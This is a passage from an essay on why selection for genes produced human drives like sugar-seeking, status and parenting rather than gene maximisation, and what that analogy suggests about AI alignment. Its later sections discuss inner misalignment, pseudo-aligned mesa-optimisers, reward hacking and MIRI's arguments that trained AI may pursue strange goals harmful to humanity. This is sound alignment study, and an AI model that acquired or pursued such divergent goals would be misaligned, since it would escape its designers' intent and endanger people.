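# Decomposition failure: why selection for genes did not produce drives that maximise gene copies

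## Background: genes, drives and two kinds of misalignment

Natural selection shaped people by favouring whichever genes left the most copies, yet people want food, safety, respect, sex and children, and hardly anyone wants gene copies as such. Decomposition failure is one explanation of this mismatch. On this explanation, people evolved to pursue subgoals instead of the overall objective. Subgoals are simpler aims, such as eating or earning respect, whose pursuit used to lead to more gene copies. A drive is an inborn motivation to pursue a subgoal for its own sake. Replacing one objective with several subgoals is a decomposition, and it has failed if people pursue the subgoals well but the subgoals no longer add up to the objective. The standard example is gamete donation, the giving of sperm or eggs so that other people can have children. It would spread a donor's genes with little effort,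 yet almost nobody does it as often as possible.

People who worry about advanced AI became interested in this case because training an AI system somewhat resembles selection. Both change a system in many small steps towards whatever scores well, and either may produce a system that pursues something other than the score.

### Selection and fitness

Selection is a change in how common genes are. Members of a population carry different versions of the same gene, and if one version causes its carriers to have more offspring than average, that version becomes more common. Suppose a tenth of a population has a trait that offspring inherit from their parents, and each member with the trait leaves 2.2 surviving offspring while everyone else leaves 2.0. The trait's share rises to 10.9 per cent in the next generation and, if the advantage stays the same, to about 93 per cent after fifty generations.

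*Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, Rubin's 2024 introduction to the philosophy of the subject, gives the general form as dx/dt = x(f − f̄), where x is the trait's share of the population, f is the trait's fitness and f̄ is the population's average fitness. The share grows whenever f is larger than f̄, however small the difference.

Fitness in this sense belongs to a gene, or to a design that genes build, not to a person. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) quotes the biologist Alan Grafen, who defines it as "the number of offspring that a given design of animal will on average produce". Symons, an anthropologist, was arguing against colleagues who studied human evolution by counting people's children, and he lists several ways that counting misleads. For example, if fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still leave the fewest offspring,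 because they were the sickest to begin with. Counting offspring would then make a useful adaptation (a trait that selection shaped for some effect) look harmful.

One childless person is not evidence that anything has gone wrong with the human design, because the relevant quantity is the average number of copies a gene or design leaves in later generations, relative to its rivals.

### Copies through relatives

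A gene can also spread through its carrier's relatives, who are more likely than strangers to have the same gene. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton included this effect in the measure of fitness. As Rubin defines it, an individual's inclusive genetic fitness is the number of offspring it has, minus those it owes to others' help, plus r times the number of offspring it causes others to have, where r is its relatedness to them. Suppose an animal has three young, one of which survived only because the animal's sibling brought food, and the animal in turn helps that sibling raise one extra. The animal's inclusive fitness is 2 + r × 1, or 2.5 if r is one half.

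In one of Rubin's formulas, relatedness (r) is the chance that a carrier's social partner also has the trait, minus the chance that a non-carrier's partner has it. It is easily misread as the share of DNA that two animals have in common. If the two chances are 70 and 20 per cent, r is 0.5. If animals mix at random, the chances are equal and r is zero. For full siblings r is normally one half, and for first cousins one eighth.

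Hamilton's rule follows. A behaviour that costs the actor c offspring and brings the recipient b offspring will spread when

rb − c > 0.

With b = 2 and c = 1, helping a random stranger gives a net loss of one. Helping a full sibling gives exactly zero, the break-even point behind J. B. S. Haldane's quip that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

Wild turkeys give a case with real numbers. As Science News' *Why a turkey helps a pal find a mate* reports, the biologist Alan Krakauer studied males that court in pairs, one of them acting as sidekick to a brother or half-brother. With a sidekick, the dominant male fathered about six more chicks than he would have alone. Males who courted alone averaged barely one. Taking r as one half, the sidekick's account reads 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2, so he does better by helping. (A course page from the University of Maryland gives the result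 as 1.7.)

The relatives need not be so close. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, used records from a valley in Sheffield where birds whose own nests have failed often help feed another pair's chicks. Helpers had an average relatedness of only 0.16 to the brood, and a fair number helped unrelated birds. Each helper added about 0.29 young males to the next year's breeding population, which after weighting is worth only about 0.05 to the helper. Helping also lowers the helper's own chance of survival, but the study still found a net benefit.

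Biologists still disagree about how general Hamilton's rule is and how much it explains. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) proposes a family of nested rules to settle the question of generality, while *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) treats how much the rule explains as a matter for legitimate debate. For human drives, this dispute matters less than the underlying point that a gene can spread through nieces as well as daughters, so someone who skips parenthood to help a sister raise her children has not necessarily left fewer copies of their genes.

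### In what sense evolution "tries"

Neither genes nor selection can want anything, so although writers on evolution often say that genes have interests, or that evolution tries to maximise fitness, these claims are false if taken literally. *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1995) defines the fitness interest of a set of genes as whatever outcome would do most to replicate those genes, which doesn't imply that the genes want that outcome.

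Even so, Cosmides and Tooby distrust the term. Different genes in one body can do best under different conditions, so an individual has no single fitness interest. The term also encourages people to picture organisms as pursuing fitness, when the actual link between selection and behaviour is less direct. Selection spreads some patterns of DNA at the expense of others, and that DNA guides the growth of the mechanisms, including those in the brain, that produce behaviour. Selection never adjusts what an individual does in a particular situation. It depends on how a design performed on average, over many generations and what Cosmides and Tooby put at trillions of situations. They expect organisms to cope well with situations that were common and important, and to have no adaptations for those that were rare and trivial.

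"Evolution tried to make humans maximise fitness" is therefore acceptable shorthand for the claim that designs that left more copies displaced designs that left fewer. Symons would reject even the shorthand, because he thinks fitness maximising is "instantiated nowhere, neither in the design nor in the designer". If he is right, it is unclear whether there was ever a goal that people could fail to meet.

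### Executing adaptations and maximising fitness

Cosmides and Tooby describe organisms as "adaptation executors, and not fitness pursuers". A fitness pursuer would work out in each situation which action would produce the most copies of its genes. An adaptation executor instead uses the mechanisms it inherited, which produce copies only to the extent that present conditions resemble those in which the mechanisms evolved.

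The taste for sugar is the usual example. Read the Sequences, a site that hosts the essays of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes taste buds as fitted to a world of apples, roast rabbit and near-starvation. People now have the same taste buds in a world of cheap, heavily advertised chocolate. According to Yudkowsky and Grognor in *Adaptation Executors*, a fitness-maximising tongue would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful in a person with too many calories and too few micronutrients. Human tongues do not do this. Symons does not find this puzzling, because calling the taste for sugar an adaptation is a claim about the past, which holds whether or not the taste does anyone any good today.

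The ancestral environment is the set of conditions under which selection shaped a given drive, not one place or period. Symons treats it as a set of specific features, such as the hours of foraging needed to obtain a calorie. He counts an environment as new if even one feature that matters to some adaptation has moved outside its historic range. Balance still works because gravity has not changed, but sugar now takes far less effort to obtain. Cosmides and Tooby add that humans spent over 99 per cent of their evolutionary history as hunter-gatherers, which leaves little time for selection to have adapted them to farming, and even less to supermarkets.

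This changes which questions are worth asking. When a woman salts her eggs, it is better to ask what mechanism makes salt taste good, and how that mechanism suited the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. Cosmides and Tooby mock the researcher who instead wonders how salting the eggs raises her fitness.

Besides sugar, Symons gives the example of drug use from fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Tobacco and cannabis reached them recently. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked, which seriously harmed their health. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back, to get enough to last twelve hours. Men who smoked were poorer, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. Symons argues that the drugs act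 on brain mechanisms that evolved before the Efe had either of them. He therefore sees no reason to expect a hidden benefit, which anyone who thinks people maximise fitness would have to look for.

He makes the same point about family size. Most people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could. They know they could have more, since everybody knows of some couple of ordinary means with a very large family, but few copy them. This example matters more than sugar for the comparison with AI, because people understand the consequence for reproduction and still choose to have fewer children.

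### Outer and inner misalignment

The comparison uses two terms from machine learning, outer misalignment and inner misalignment. A programmer trains a neural network by writing an objective, a formula that scores the network's behaviour, rather than by writing the behaviour directly. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers until the scores are high. In outer misalignment, the objective or reward used in training differs from what the designer wants. In inner misalignment, the goal that the trained system acquires differs from the objective used to train it.

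Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out this division in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, but they define the inner problem more narrowly than is usual. Their version concerns only trained systems that are themselves optimisers, meaning systems that search through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimiser and its objective the base objective. A trained network that runs a search of its own is a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"), and what it searches for is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, and nobody writes it down.

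Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes, where it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red. A rule that gave 1 for reaching anything red and 0 otherwise would produce exactly the same scores in every training maze, so the scores cannot be used to tell which rule the agent has learned. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a blue door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to something red. They call an agent that does the latter pseudo-aligned, because its goal matched the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

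The same maze can show an outer failure. Suppose the designer wanted the agent to leave the building but rewarded it for touching doors because that seemed close enough. An agent that went back and forth between two doors all day would be doing exactly what it was rewarded for, so the fault would lie in the reward.

### The argument from evolution

Hubinger and colleagues then take an example of the inner gap from biology, though it is disputable whether the example fits. Evolution is the base optimiser, and inclusive genetic fitness is roughly the base objective. In their account, plants merely carry out rules that selection set in advance. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, and so produce behaviour with no precedent in evolution, such as building computers. But these goals are not evolution's objective. People generally do not care how common their gene variants are, and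 some decide not to have children.

From this comes an argument that is now common in discussions of AI risk:

1. Evolution optimised humans for fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue fitness.
3. So an AI system that people train on some objective may not pursue that objective.

The "may" in the third step is important. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and rely on other arguments for their case. One example is enough to refute the claim that strong optimisation for an objective always yields a mind that shares it, but it does not show how often the mismatch occurs, or whether gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm for neural networks, is prone to it in the way that selection was.

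The second step also leaves the cause of the mismatch unexplained. People might fail to pursue fitness because their drives are too weak, because their drives are directed at the wrong things, or because the environment changed and drives that once worked well no longer do. An engineer trying to avoid the same result would need a different solution for each cause.

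## The argument that evolution chose the wrong subgoals

Weak drives and misdirected drives both lead to few gene copies, so we cannot tell which is to blame just from the number of children people have. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight proposes a way to tell them apart. The undated essay was inspired by Eli Tyre's post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, which argues that the human drive for status still works very well in modern life.

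### One question split into two

The essay has an imaginary friend, Alice, who buys a grapefruit or starts a weekly board game night. If someone asks Alice why, she won't mention her genes. She will say that she was hungry, or that it sounded fun. Whatever evolution did to Alice, it did by way of simpler goals like these. So dynomight replaces the question of how well evolution aligned people to fitness with two others:

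- How well did evolution decompose fitness into subgoals?
- How well did evolution align people to those subgoals?

Aligning people to a subgoal, in this sense, means giving them drives that keep them pursuing it, even in environments their ancestors never encountered.

An incentive can be strong enough and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose a company wants profit and pays its sales staff a bonus for each contract they sign. If they sign hardly any, the bonus is too small. If they sign thousands at a loss, the bonus is large enough but rewards the wrong thing. A bigger bonus would make idle staff work harder, but it would also produce more loss-making contracts.

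dynomight thinks human evolution mostly resembles the company with the loss-making contracts. People care a great deal about the subgoals, and go on caring after they learn where the subgoals came from. The essay makes them look "contingent and kind of grubby", and its author was presumably writing it for the sake of status or friendship, but reports that understanding this changes nothing.

### Selection never rewarded a subgoal as such

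An obvious objection is that the split into subgoals makes no sense, because selection depends only on gene copies. If someone is wonderful at making attractive people laugh but never has children or helps relatives have them, the genes behind that talent don't spread. dynomight concedes this point: "There is no optimization for sub-goals." But Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that selection acts on particular traits and that fitness only measures how strongly.

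dynomight rescues the split with the example of rotting smells. While selection was favouring gene copies, it also happened to produce people who keep away from things that smell rotten. Surely, then, it would have done at least as well if avoiding rotten smells had been the whole aim. So a strong drive is evidence that alignment can succeed. A missing drive proves little, because the subgoal may simply not have mattered.

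A strong drive does show that selection can build a drive of that sort, but this reply's claim that direct selection would have done at least as well is less secure. A breeder who selected animals purely for keeping away from rotting smells might produce animals that refuse to leave the nest. They would do perfectly in the breeder's pens but starve anywhere else. Wild animals also had to find food and mates, so they could not avoid the smells by staying in the nest. A drive that evolved alongside these other demands may therefore work better in new conditions than one bred for on its own.

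The bigger problem with the claim about missing drives is that if finding a strong drive would make someone more confident that alignment is easy, failing to find one must make them at least slightly less confident. How much less depends on how likely they thought a strong drive was beforehand.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is easy. They pick a possible subgoal at random. Most possible subgoals never mattered to reproduction, so they expect to find a strong drive only 6 per cent of the time if alignment is easy and 2 per cent if it is hard. Finding a strong drive raises their estimate that alignment is easy to 75 per cent, while finding none lowers it only to 49 per cent. This fits the reply well. If they instead pick a subgoal that clearly did matter, and the chances of a strong drive are 90 per cent if alignment is easy and 30 per cent if it is hard,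 finding one again raises their estimate to 75 per cent, but finding none lowers it to 12.5 per cent.

These figures are only illustrative, but they show a conflict in the essay, because dynomight then considers only subgoals that mattered a lot. A missing drive for one of those can't be excused by calling the subgoal unimportant, so a low score should count against alignment, possibly quite heavily.

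### Drawing the target around the arrow

Restricting the argument to important subgoals addresses a different worry, that any common behaviour could be labelled a target after the fact. People today spend a lot of time watching short videos on their phones, but this doesn't show that aligning people to watch short videos is easy. The same inference is much more plausible for not starving, although selection did not favour avoiding starvation for its own sake either. According to dynomight, the difference is that avoiding starvation is a durable subgoal with a strong link to reproduction in the ancestral environment, and watching videos is not.

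Tyre raises the same doubt about status in a footnote. Perhaps the drive for status only seems to have survived modern life because people use the word "status" for whichever parts of it survived. A commenter on the post gives the example of grooming, which is a mark of status in some primates. Learning this did not make the commenter seek chances to be groomed. If people did care about being groomed, it would presumably count as part of human status.

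Dynomight borrows a list of targets from Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010) to avoid choosing them personally. *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* revises Abraham Maslow's 1943 hierarchy of needs, the pyramid with hunger and thirst at the bottom and self-actualisation (fulfilling one's creative potential) at the top. It keeps most of the lower levels, removes self-actualisation, and puts finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting at the top.

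The same four explain what they count as a fundamental need in a reply to critics, *Pyramid Power* (Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues, 2010). A need must have been clearly linked to reproductive fitness through a substantial part of human evolution, and there must be a strong case that it matters to all human beings. They think self-actualisation fails both tests. Wanting something very much, such as a jewel-encrusted phone, would presumably not make it a need either.

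Using the psychologists' list is better than picking subgoals to suit the argument, since the psychologists had no stake in a dispute about alignment, but it doesn't remove the problem. Kenrick and colleagues say that evolutionary theorists presume that a recurrent pattern of behaviour reflects mechanisms that raised ancestors' reproductive success. To that extent, the list starts from behaviour that evolution had already produced. Requiring the motives to be universal may make this worse. A motive that guided foragers well but lapsed among people in rich countries would have trouble qualifying, which would leave the list with the motives that lasted. High scores for a list compiled this way are therefore less surprising than they look.

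Critics also dispute the pyramid's contents. Peterson and Park (2010), in *What Happened to Self-Actualization?*, welcome its evolutionary basis but think it may be premature to reduce self-actualisation to status and reproduction. Schaller and colleagues respond to other critics, who objected that the pyramid fits mammals in general better than it fits humans.

### The seven scores

dynomight scores each subgoal from 0 to 10, where 0 means that modern people disregard it completely and 10 means that they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did.

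| Subgoal | What it covers in the essay | Score | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate physiological needs | Air, food, water, warmth | 9.5 | People still avoid freezing and starving, but many eat badly |
| Self-protection | Avoiding violence and accidents | 9 | Strong interest, but people could do more about risks such as traffic |
| Affiliation | Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could make more friends with moderate effort, and don't |
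| Status and esteem | Being liked and respected | 10 | No sign of lost interest; perhaps it deserves 11 |
| Mate acquisition | Time and sex with attractive people | 8 | Technology offers substitutes and other things compete for attention |
| Mate retention | Keeping those people around | 8 | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but the comparison with tribal bands is very uncertain |
| Parenting | Nurturing cute things | 7 | Fertility is falling, yet people go to great lengths to have children |

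The mean is 57.5 divided by 7, or 8.2. The essay's author writes "I made up some numbers" and expects other people's numbers to differ, but thinks the conclusion that alignment to the subgoals is "not bad" is fairly robust.

The result is robust in the narrow sense that large changes to one or two scores move the mean only modestly, because each subgoal accounts for only a seventh of it. If the parenting score falls from 7 to 3, the mean falls to 7.6. If affiliation falls from 6 to 3 instead, the mean is 7.8, and if both fall to 3, it is 7.2.

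But the result is robust because the scores are averaged, which is a strange thing to do here. A parenting score of zero, with the other scores unchanged, also gives 7.2, even though a population with no interest in raising children would die out. Reproduction is more like a chain, in which a person has to survive, find a mate and bring up the children. Multiplying the scores as fractions gives about 0.23, or zero if the parenting score is zero. That isn't right either, since someone with few friends can still have a large family. Still, the result that dynomight calls "remarkably high" depends on averaging, a choice that nobody has defended.

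Another problem with the scale is that it requires knowing how strongly people's ancestors pursued each thing. dynomight admits to being very unsure of this for mate retention, and there seems to be little reason to be much surer about friendship or status among Pleistocene foragers.

The perfect score for status may also measure the wrong thing, since it reflects how strongly people want status and not how accurately they judge their own. Robin Hanson, in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, argues that people increasingly overestimate their relative status as they get richer. If he is right, people want status as much as ever but have become worse at telling whether they have it.

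### Checking the list against its source

The seven labels come from Kenrick and colleagues, who say, much as dynomight does, that an animal "must accomplish many subsidiary goals" to reproduce. But dynomight wrote the descriptions of the subgoals, and some of them depart from the paper.

The clearest case is family, which the essay groups with friends under affiliation. Kenrick and colleagues criticise Maslow for the same grouping. They point out that parents and children take for granted an imbalance of giving and receiving that would end a friendship, and they want to treat care for kin as a separate system. They count investment in siblings, nieces and cousins as reproductive effort. Yet kin care has no level of its own in their finished pyramid, so the essay doesn't score it, which is an awkward omission when the objective is inclusive genetic fitness.

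dynomight's version of the parenting motive also differs from the paper's. In the paper, cues such as the nearness of one's own children, their smiles and their distress trigger the motive, which grows stronger once a person becomes a parent. Schaller and colleagues say that people satisfy the need by raising children to reproductive age. This is mostly a motive to look after children who already exist. dynomight scores it largely by how much people want to have children, citing frozen eggs, fertility treatment and falling birth rates. But a couple may be devoted to an only child and not want another. If the motive is to care for children, a score of 7 may be too low. The list has no drive to have many children, and that absence would then partly explain the falling birth rate, which would help the case for decomposition failure.

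The paper and the essay differ less on self-protection. The main threats in the paper are violent people and contagious disease, while the essay deducts a point for poor handling of uncertainty and of risks like traffic.

Kenrick and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a motive has a single measurable strength. In their account, which motive is active depends on the circumstances. A person having lunch with the boss will forget both food and promotion if a scorpion crawls up one leg, but probably not if an ant does. Someone who appears to have little interest in friendship may just encounter few of the cues that arouse it. Kenrick and colleagues say that much of their scheme "remains in the realm of speculation", and they never try to measure how well the seven motives have survived modern life.

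### The argument in numbered steps

The essay never sets its argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Selection favoured designs that left more gene copies, so gene copies are the objective by which to judge human drives.
2. In the ancestral environment, people who pursued the seven subgoals well tended to leave more copies, and so people inherited drives to pursue them.
3. People today still pursue the seven subgoals strongly.
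4. The most effective way to leave gene copies today is to donate gametes to as many people as possible, and none of the seven subgoals gives people a reason to do that.
5. People lose far more copies by ignoring gamete donation than by pursuing the seven subgoals half-heartedly.
6. Therefore evolution failed mainly in its choice of subgoals, not in getting people to pursue them.

Premise 4 rests on a thought experiment. Someone who wanted to maximise copies of their genes would ignore friends, sex, relationships, parenting, jobs, money and status, and spend their life donating sperm. dynomight mentions a Dutch donor who may have a thousand biological children. Sperm donation was impossible in the ancestral environment, so people have no drive to do it, however well they pursue the things they do have drives for.

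Premise 5 is mine to the extent that the essay only implies it, by saying that no other reproductive strategy comes close.

Without it, premises 1 to 4 show that the set of subgoals has a gap, but not that the gap is the main reason people leave fewer gene copies than they could.

### What the objections attack

Sotala's view that selection acts on traits and has no overall target challenges premise 1, because without an overall objective there was nothing to decompose. The objection that the subgoals were chosen to fit the outcome challenges premises 2 and 3, because a list of the motives that lasted will make people look well aligned to their subgoals whether or not they are.

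dynomight also considers the objection that the fault lies in the subgoals after all. Gamete donation is an edge case, on this view, and birth rates are falling because people don't care enough about parenting. This attacks premise 5 directly and premise 3 to a lesser degree. The essay partly accepts it, since one of its closing lessons is that most people in Western countries could have more children if they cared more about parenting.

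Weak parenting and bad decomposition may not be different faults, however. Kenrick and colleagues stress that time and energy are finite, so effort spent on attracting mates is not available for raising children. A set of subgoals therefore needs an exchange rate between them. Suppose a couple decide against a third child for the sake of their careers. One could say that their parenting drive is too weak, or that evolution set the wrong exchange rate between parenting and status. If the exchange rate is part of the decomposition, the objection about parenting becomes another example of decomposition failure; otherwise it stands. The essay doesn't say whether the exchange rate is included, and the conclusion in step 6 depends on it.

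The rival conclusion is that evolution did not really fail. People with access to birth control still have babies on purpose, undergo difficult treatment to do so, and in some cases select embryos for their genes, though one can imagine a world in which they stopped having babies altogether. dynomight calls this a remarkable success given how much has changed, and says that evolution should be judged relative to the size of that change. This is an objection to the standard in premise 1, under which falling far short of the maximum counts as failure, and not to premise 4.

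The essay replies that people's failure to pursue gamete donation is too large to dismiss, because it considers donation the best reproductive strategy since conquering much of Eurasia. It also gives culture some of the credit for people having children, because many parents bring up their children to want them. This weakens premise 3, since part of the 7 for parenting may come from upbringing rather than an inborn drive. The role of culture also leads to a worry about AI. If artificial systems pass ideas to one another, dynomight expects the ideas that encourage copying to spread, whatever goal the designers chose.

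dynomight presents the two conclusions as contradictory, but they conflict only if "failed" means the same thing in both. The sales staff in the earlier example may have cost their company most of its possible profit without bankrupting it. Likewise, people may leave far fewer copies than they could and still leave enough to keep the species going. For the question of why people don't maximise gene copies, the distance from the maximum is the relevant one, which favours the decomposition argument. For the question of whether human drives collapsed in a new environment, the rival conclusion has the better of it.

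### Did intelligence break the decomposition?

According to the essay, the failure occurred because people are clever. Their ability to think and plan makes them good at reward hacking, which means getting a reward without producing the result it was meant to encourage. Unlike a less intelligent animal with the same desires, they can build factories to make sex toys and mine rare minerals to make computer chips that generate pornography.

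This explanation fits the deductions for affiliation and mate acquisition, where dynomight blames substitutes such as television, better than it fits gamete donation. A man who never donates sperm is passing up an opportunity that other people's intelligence created and that he is able to understand, rather than hacking anything. If he had wanted gene copies, he would have worked out that he should go to a clinic. So intelligence seems to have widened the gap between the subgoals and the objective by making both the substitutes and the clinics possible, but the gap existed because his drives never included the objective.

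People also resist some hacks they could easily use. A commenter on the essay points out that most people would happily eat sweets with no calories, but would be horrified to raise an imitation child or take a pill that supplied the feelings of parenthood without the child. The commenter suggests that humans evolved a general aversion to substitutes for the things that matter most. That is a guess, and the appetite for television and pornography counts against it. But if it is even partly right, cleverness alone does not make people abandon the purpose a drive evolved to serve.

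## The view that the failure is large and a warning about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They accept most of the facts behind the decomposition argument but draw a different conclusion from dynomight, who thinks humans were aligned fairly well to badly chosen subgoals. Yudkowsky and Soares think the alignment plainly failed, because humans have no drive to maximise copies of their genes, the one thing selection favoured. They expect AI training to go wrong in the same way, with much worse consequences.

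### A thousand desires instead of one aim

In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why evolution didn't produce people who wanted to spread their genes. Such people would have sex only to reproduce, and would stop eating sweets once sweets harmed them. Women past childbearing age would look after their grandchildren until they became a net drain on resources, and would then kill themselves. Nobody would need a separate desire for food, because they would know they had to eat to have descendants. Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle.

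Yudkowsky explains the absence of a drive to maximise gene copies by the order in which things evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal that likes the taste of apples can learn how to get more of them, even if it can't work out that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which keeps it alive through the winter so that it can mate in spring. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. Replacing all those rewards with a single aim would have meant rebuilding the brain, but selection works by small changes to whatever already exists. No one had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, either. Humans therefore ended up with many separate desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

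The taste for sugar is one of these desires. Yudkowsky notes in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* that ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment.

dynomight could agree with all of this. The dispute is over whether a strong drive for a subgoal counts as good news. As with the sales staff and their bonus, a strong desire for a stand-in may do more damage than a weak one once people are able to get the stand-in without the thing it used to stand for.

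### Three claims that Soares separates

Soares, under his username, tries to tidy up the debate: So8res (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, complains that people run several claims together. He separates them as follows:

1. Humans do not literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness, and they regularly trade it off against other things.
2. If an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.
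3. Niceness is not a default. AIs won't give humanity a significant share of the universe out of a spirit of cooperation unless something makes them do so.

He hopes that everyone will grant the first, and supports it with two imaginary offers. One would replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module. The enjoyment once led our ancestors to settle in safe places with plenty of food, and the module would be better at finding such places. If the person fears becoming less attractive to mates, the offer includes a boost that exactly cancels the loss. A fitness maximiser would accept, but Soares would refuse. Since the offer would leave his reproductive prospects no worse, his refusal must come from valuing something other than reproduction.

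The other offer is to be killed immediately and have one's atoms rebuilt into an entity that spreads one's genes as effectively as anything made from those atoms could. A fitness maximiser would consider this close to the best possible offer, while most people would presumably find it abhorrent. So even an enormous number of gene copies does not outweigh everything else people care about.

Fear of death might explain that refusal just as well. Soares says he would gladly be replaced by something that pursued what he would want after fuller reflection, which suggests that he isn't refusing because he fears death. But he also expects that such a successor would soon bring him back, so a fear of permanent death could still explain the refusal.

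Neither offer measures how much people care about fitness, because someone could care a good deal about it and still refuse to die for it. This matters for the second claim, which concerns what happens to something an agent values only partly or indirectly, but not for the first, which only denies that people are maximisers.

Soares supports the second claim by arguing that two standards that agree in ordinary cases often disagree about extreme ones. Tall people tend to be heavy, for example, but the tallest person alive is not the heaviest. An AI that cared about friendship, art and fun along with some alien goals might behave well while its options were limited. If it could choose among extreme outcomes, it would choose the best one by its own standard, which would probably not be very good by ours. Soares imagines it inventing the equivalent of condoms for goodness, which would let it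 get everything it wanted from the stars without any real fun taking place.

Soares also anticipates the objection, which Kaj Sotala has developed, that evolution had no target to miss. He agrees that evolution can't want anything but doesn't find this comforting. People would not change their behaviour if evolution turned out to have clear wishes, and an AI might be just as unmoved by human wishes, or dismiss them as too incoherent to count as goals. The comparison is imperfect, since people do have wishes and can correct an AI during training, but it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks missing a vague target is harmless.

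In the post, Soares puts off arguing for the third claim until another occasion. The opposing view is that an AI, like a person, will have to work through subgoals and deal with others who treat it according to whether they can trust it. On this view, these pressures made humans honest and fair, and might do the same for an AI. Soares calls this wishful thinking about where human niceness came from. The missing argument also weakens his case for the second claim, which partly depends on the third. An AI with strange goals and a real commitment to fairness might leave people plenty of room to pursue their own goals.

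### Caring about children without caring about genes

One objection to the first claim is that people care about having children, often enormously, and that this is close to caring about fitness. Soares answers that caring about children is compatible with his argument. He asks parents to imagine that their children were about to move from biological bodies to silicon. If the parents would not protest that almost everything valuable was about to be lost, they love their children but are fairly indifferent to their children's genomes. Adoptive parents already love children who did not inherit their genes.

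In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue by Zack M. Davis, a pessimist named Doomimir makes the argument. He says the connection between parental love and fitness has weakened in industrial society, because parents have more ways to help their children that don't increase the number of gene copies. For example, a couple might spend money on one child's education that could have fed three more children. He thinks the connection would break completely if people could upload their minds to computers.

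Soares's answer shows that loving children is different from maximising gene copies, but not that the love does little to spread genes. For now, nearly everyone who raises a child also helps pass on genes, usually their own, and separating the two completely would require technology that doesn't exist. People who think evolution succeeded, such as Jacob Cannell, can therefore accept Soares's first claim and still reject his pessimism.

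Shoshannah Tekofsky, a commenter on the post, rejects even the first claim. She knows people who base all their major life decisions on how many children they will have and how well those children will do. She thinks humans are mediocre fitness maximisers whose environment is changing unusually fast. Birth control broke the link between sex and children, but it gave an advantage to people who want children for their own sake, and she thinks selection would catch up after a few generations of stable conditions.

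Other commenters point out that Tekofsky herself calls such people a small minority. Rob Bensinger proposes a test of what even these parents want. Suppose that having many poor children with few prospects led to more descendants than having a few prosperous ones. A fitness maximiser would be strongly tempted to have the many poor children. A parent who reacted with revulsion would show that they valued their children's happiness for its own sake. Tekofsky later attributed part of the disagreement to definitions, since she would still call someone an optimiser if fear kept them from doing what they knew was best. On Soares's stricter definition, the first claim still holds despite her examples. Her point about selection catching up is a stronger objection to the pessimistic view, because if she is right, the mismatch is temporary.

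### Why the gap should widen

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, lists 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, and two consecutive points rely on evolution. Point 16 is that training a system very hard on an exact objective does not put that objective inside the system. His evidence is human evolution, which he calls "the only case we know about". One case is thin evidence, but he also argues on theoretical grounds that the result will repeat, because a search with limited resources will find designs that merely perform well before it finds designs that contain the objective. The history in his earlier essay would be an example, since organisms found apples tasty long before any of them had a concept of fitness.

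Point 15 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is about timing. Human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness late, when contraception and much other technology arrived in a burst that was very fast compared with selection. It had not diverged when people took up farming, which Yudkowsky places about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year growth in human ability. He expects a sharp gain in an AI's abilities to cause many failures at about the same time, after a long period in which the system seemed fine. He thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but doubts that they will get either.

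In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress how hard it is to predict the results of selection. People inherited a taste for sugar, then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only that selection rewarded energy intake would probably not have predicted that people would work to avoid energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI companies will likewise get systems that want strange things nobody trained them to want.

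Simplicia, the optimist in Davis's dialogue, thinks this exaggerates the surprise. She argues that aliens who studied humans in the ancestral environment could have predicted that the humans' civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. She seems right that anyone who looked at the drives themselves, and not just at what selection rewarded, could have predicted the broad outline. But a taste for sugar is much easier to predict than sucralose, and if Soares is right about extreme outcomes, predicting the broad outline may not be enough.

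### A model with two attributes

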